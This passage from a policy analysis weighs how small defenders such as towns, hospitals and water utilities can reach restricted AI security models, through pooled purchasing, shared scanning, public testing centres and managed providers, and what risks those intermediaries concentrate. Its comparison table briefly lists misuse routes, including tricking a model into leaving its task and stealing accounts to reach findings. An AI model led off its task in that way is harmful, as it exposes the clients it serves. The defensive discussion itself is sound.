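Registering in advance would still take time that small teams rarely have. A quicker solution is to give standing approval to people who respond to many incidents, such as the staff of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center or a commercial response firm. The hospital would then only need to call them. It would also get help from people who know what to ask the model, and it may need their expertise more than the model itself.

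### Buying and testing together

Pooled purchasing, in which many organisations share one agreement, can bring better terms as well as lower prices. OpenAI made such an agreement with the General Services Administration in September and offered the same terms to state, local and tribal governments. The agreement discounts use, waives a licence fee of $15 per user per month and sets no minimum spend. The offer covers a public workforce of about 23 million people.

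Unlike most purchasing contracts, OpenAI's offer also makes it easier to gain access, because the company promised to approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue. That could remove much of the uncertainty about access for a town, but probably not for a private hospital. Anyone who wants Daybreak Red must still request it.

Sharing the work saves far more than sharing the contract. Suppose ten towns jointly own a program for handling building permits. With the discount, scanning it with GPT-5.6 Sol and having engineers check 100 findings would cost a town $20,500 on its own. If the ten towns shared one scan and the checking, each would pay $2,050. That would save each town $18,450, compared with $500 from the discount alone.

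A single agency can give many bodies access to security models. NATO's Communications and Information Agency does this for NATO's core institutions by working with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, enough for 1,400 of the example scans in the worked budget. This is heavy use, but the figure doesn't measure how many flaws NATO fixed. A state government could set up a similar service for its towns, though it would need skilled staff to run it.

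A public testing centre could do the same for equipment. It would buy a common pump controller, attack it in a laboratory with a restricted model, and send the findings to the manufacturer. It could also tell utilities which settings to change in the meantime. If the work costs $25,000 and 500 utilities use the controller, that is $50 per utility. The differential access framework recommends public test sites of this kind, using real equipment or a digital twin, which is a software copy of a physical system.

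Existing plans mostly serve other purposes. The federal test range is for national security agencies, and the British and American AI institutes mainly test the models rather than the equipment that towns use. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that the executive branch help start a coalition of private companies, which would help secure open-source software, small businesses and old industrial control systems. The companies could begin without new public money, but they could also leave when their priorities changed.

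### What OpenAI asks of governments

In August, OpenAI and more than 150 other organisations published an open letter on cyber defence. They called on AI companies to give under-resourced infrastructure operators funding, training and hands-on support, and to invest in authorised testing and verified fixes. Companies can do all of this voluntarily.

On 21 October, OpenAI published a blueprint for cyber defenders, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It says governments should require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of the most advanced models, companies that host models, organisations that offer AI products, and users. OpenAI also wants governments to help modernise cyber defences, encourage investment and strengthen public institutions. The blueprint calls for wider access to AI and for action on insecure software, weak access controls, and underfunded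 maintenance and recovery.

General security requirements would need a new law or regulation under an existing one, although a government can impose some conditions on its own suppliers through contracts. Replacing a town's old equipment or hiring more staff at CISA would need public money. Tax incentives for private investment would need a law and a government willing to give up revenue. Giving defenders access to models requires neither legislation nor public money, because OpenAI and its competitors already decide who gets access.

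A duty on users could make things worse for small teams if it came without funding. Many water systems already break the rules they have, and another rule would not give their operators more time to comply. Requirements for the companies that make controllers and remote access tools would probably help these utilities more, since one manufacturer can fix a problem for hundreds of them.

OpenAI would gain customers if governments spent more on AI for defence. CPO Magazine also described the company as perhaps the one most directly responsible for the changed threat, because of the Hugging Face incident. These are good reasons to ask for independent evidence before buying OpenAI's products, but weaker reasons to oppose the blueprint's security requirements, which would apply to OpenAI too.

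### How the arrangements compare

The table covers existing programmes and proposals. Where an arrangement does not yet exist, the entries describe how it would probably work.

| Arrangement | Covers a team's own code? | Works during an attack? | Cost to the team | Main way to misuse it | Who can withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security | Yes | Not for forensics | Enterprise plan and tokens | Scan someone else's code for flaws | Anthropic |
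| Partner product with a fixed interface | Depends on the product | Yes, for set tasks | The product's price | Trick the model into leaving its task | Vendor or AI company |
| Managed security provider | If the contract includes it | Yes | About $9,000 a year or more in the example | Break into the provider to reach its clients | Provider or AI company |
| Patch the Planet | Yes, for selected projects | No | Time to review patches | Steal reports of unfixed flaws | OpenAI or Trail of Bits |
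| Verified researchers | If a researcher examines it | If a researcher is available | Free, or a reward or fee | Steal a researcher's account | AI company |
| Early access for major software makers | No | No | Free, apart from installing patches | Leak flaws before a fix is ready | AI company |
| Accelerator for infrastructure vendors | Depends on the product | Yes, if the product monitors systems | The product's price | Steal a vendor's access | AI company or vendor |
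| Attack testing as a service | Yes | No | High without a subsidy | Keep clients' flaws for later attacks | Operator |
| Emergency access | Yes | Yes, if approval takes hours | Tokens, perhaps donated | Pretend to be a victim | AI company |
| Pooled purchasing | Depends on what the group buys | Only if ready beforehand | Half price for Blue in OpenAI's offer | Steal a member's account | Supplier, within the contract |
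| Public testing centre | If the centre accepts it | No | Free or subsidised | Keep flaws secret for spying | Government or AI company |

A managed provider looks like the best choice for the rural water utility in the previous section because it supplies people as well as a model. A public testing centre could also find flaws in the utility's equipment that neither the utility nor the provider can fix. The volunteer maintainer would benefit most from tested patches. None of these arrangements replaces direct access for the two-person testing firm, because its business is to direct the attacks itself. The firm might even lose clients if a government subsidised attack testing.

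### Do intermediaries concentrate power and risk?

A provider with hundreds of clients is a valuable target. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* warns that OpenAI's plan shifts more of the oversight risk onto intermediaries. It cites a report on attackers' abuse of remote management tools, which providers use to control clients' machines. The report is by Guardz, which sells security products to managed providers. In July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in one such tool, made by Kaseya, and spread ransomware through dozens of providers to as many as 1,500 businesses.

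Giving each team its own access to a restricted model also has risks, since a thief needs to steal only one account. Suppose 100 utilities each have an account, and each account has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one account is stolen that year is over 99%. If a single provider holds the only account and has a 1% chance of losing it, the chance is 1%.

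The result is less clear for the utilities. If the theft of an account also exposes the systems of every utility it serves, separate accounts expose an average of five utilities a year. The provider exposes an average of one, but only because it has a 1% chance each year of exposing all 100 at once. A state might reasonably prefer five separate incidents, which its emergency teams could handle, to even a small chance of losing every water system in the same week.

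Many small organisations already give a provider remote control of their systems, which is a risk with or without a model. Using a model adds another risk, because the provider then holds detailed findings about each client's weaknesses. A careful provider would store each client's findings separately, let the model read systems but not change them, and ask the client to approve repairs. A client such as a town can put these conditions in its contract, though it may need its state's help to check that the provider follows them.

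Control over a model is harder to share than its benefits. A provider can raise its price or drop a small client, and an AI company can cut off the provider. In its April plan, OpenAI kept the right to reduce usage limits, lower an access tier or remove access in response to growing risk or abuse. If it removed access for a provider with 100 clients, all 100 could lose the service at once. The wide access that Saxe favours would reduce this dependence for teams with the staff to use a model, but other teams would still need someone to run it for them.

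A provider can at least prepare for losing its supplier by buying a server to run an open-weight model, which no AI company could switch off. The $400,000 server from the earlier example costs about $124,000 a year over four years, including running costs. One utility could not afford that, but 100 clients could each pay $1,240 a year.
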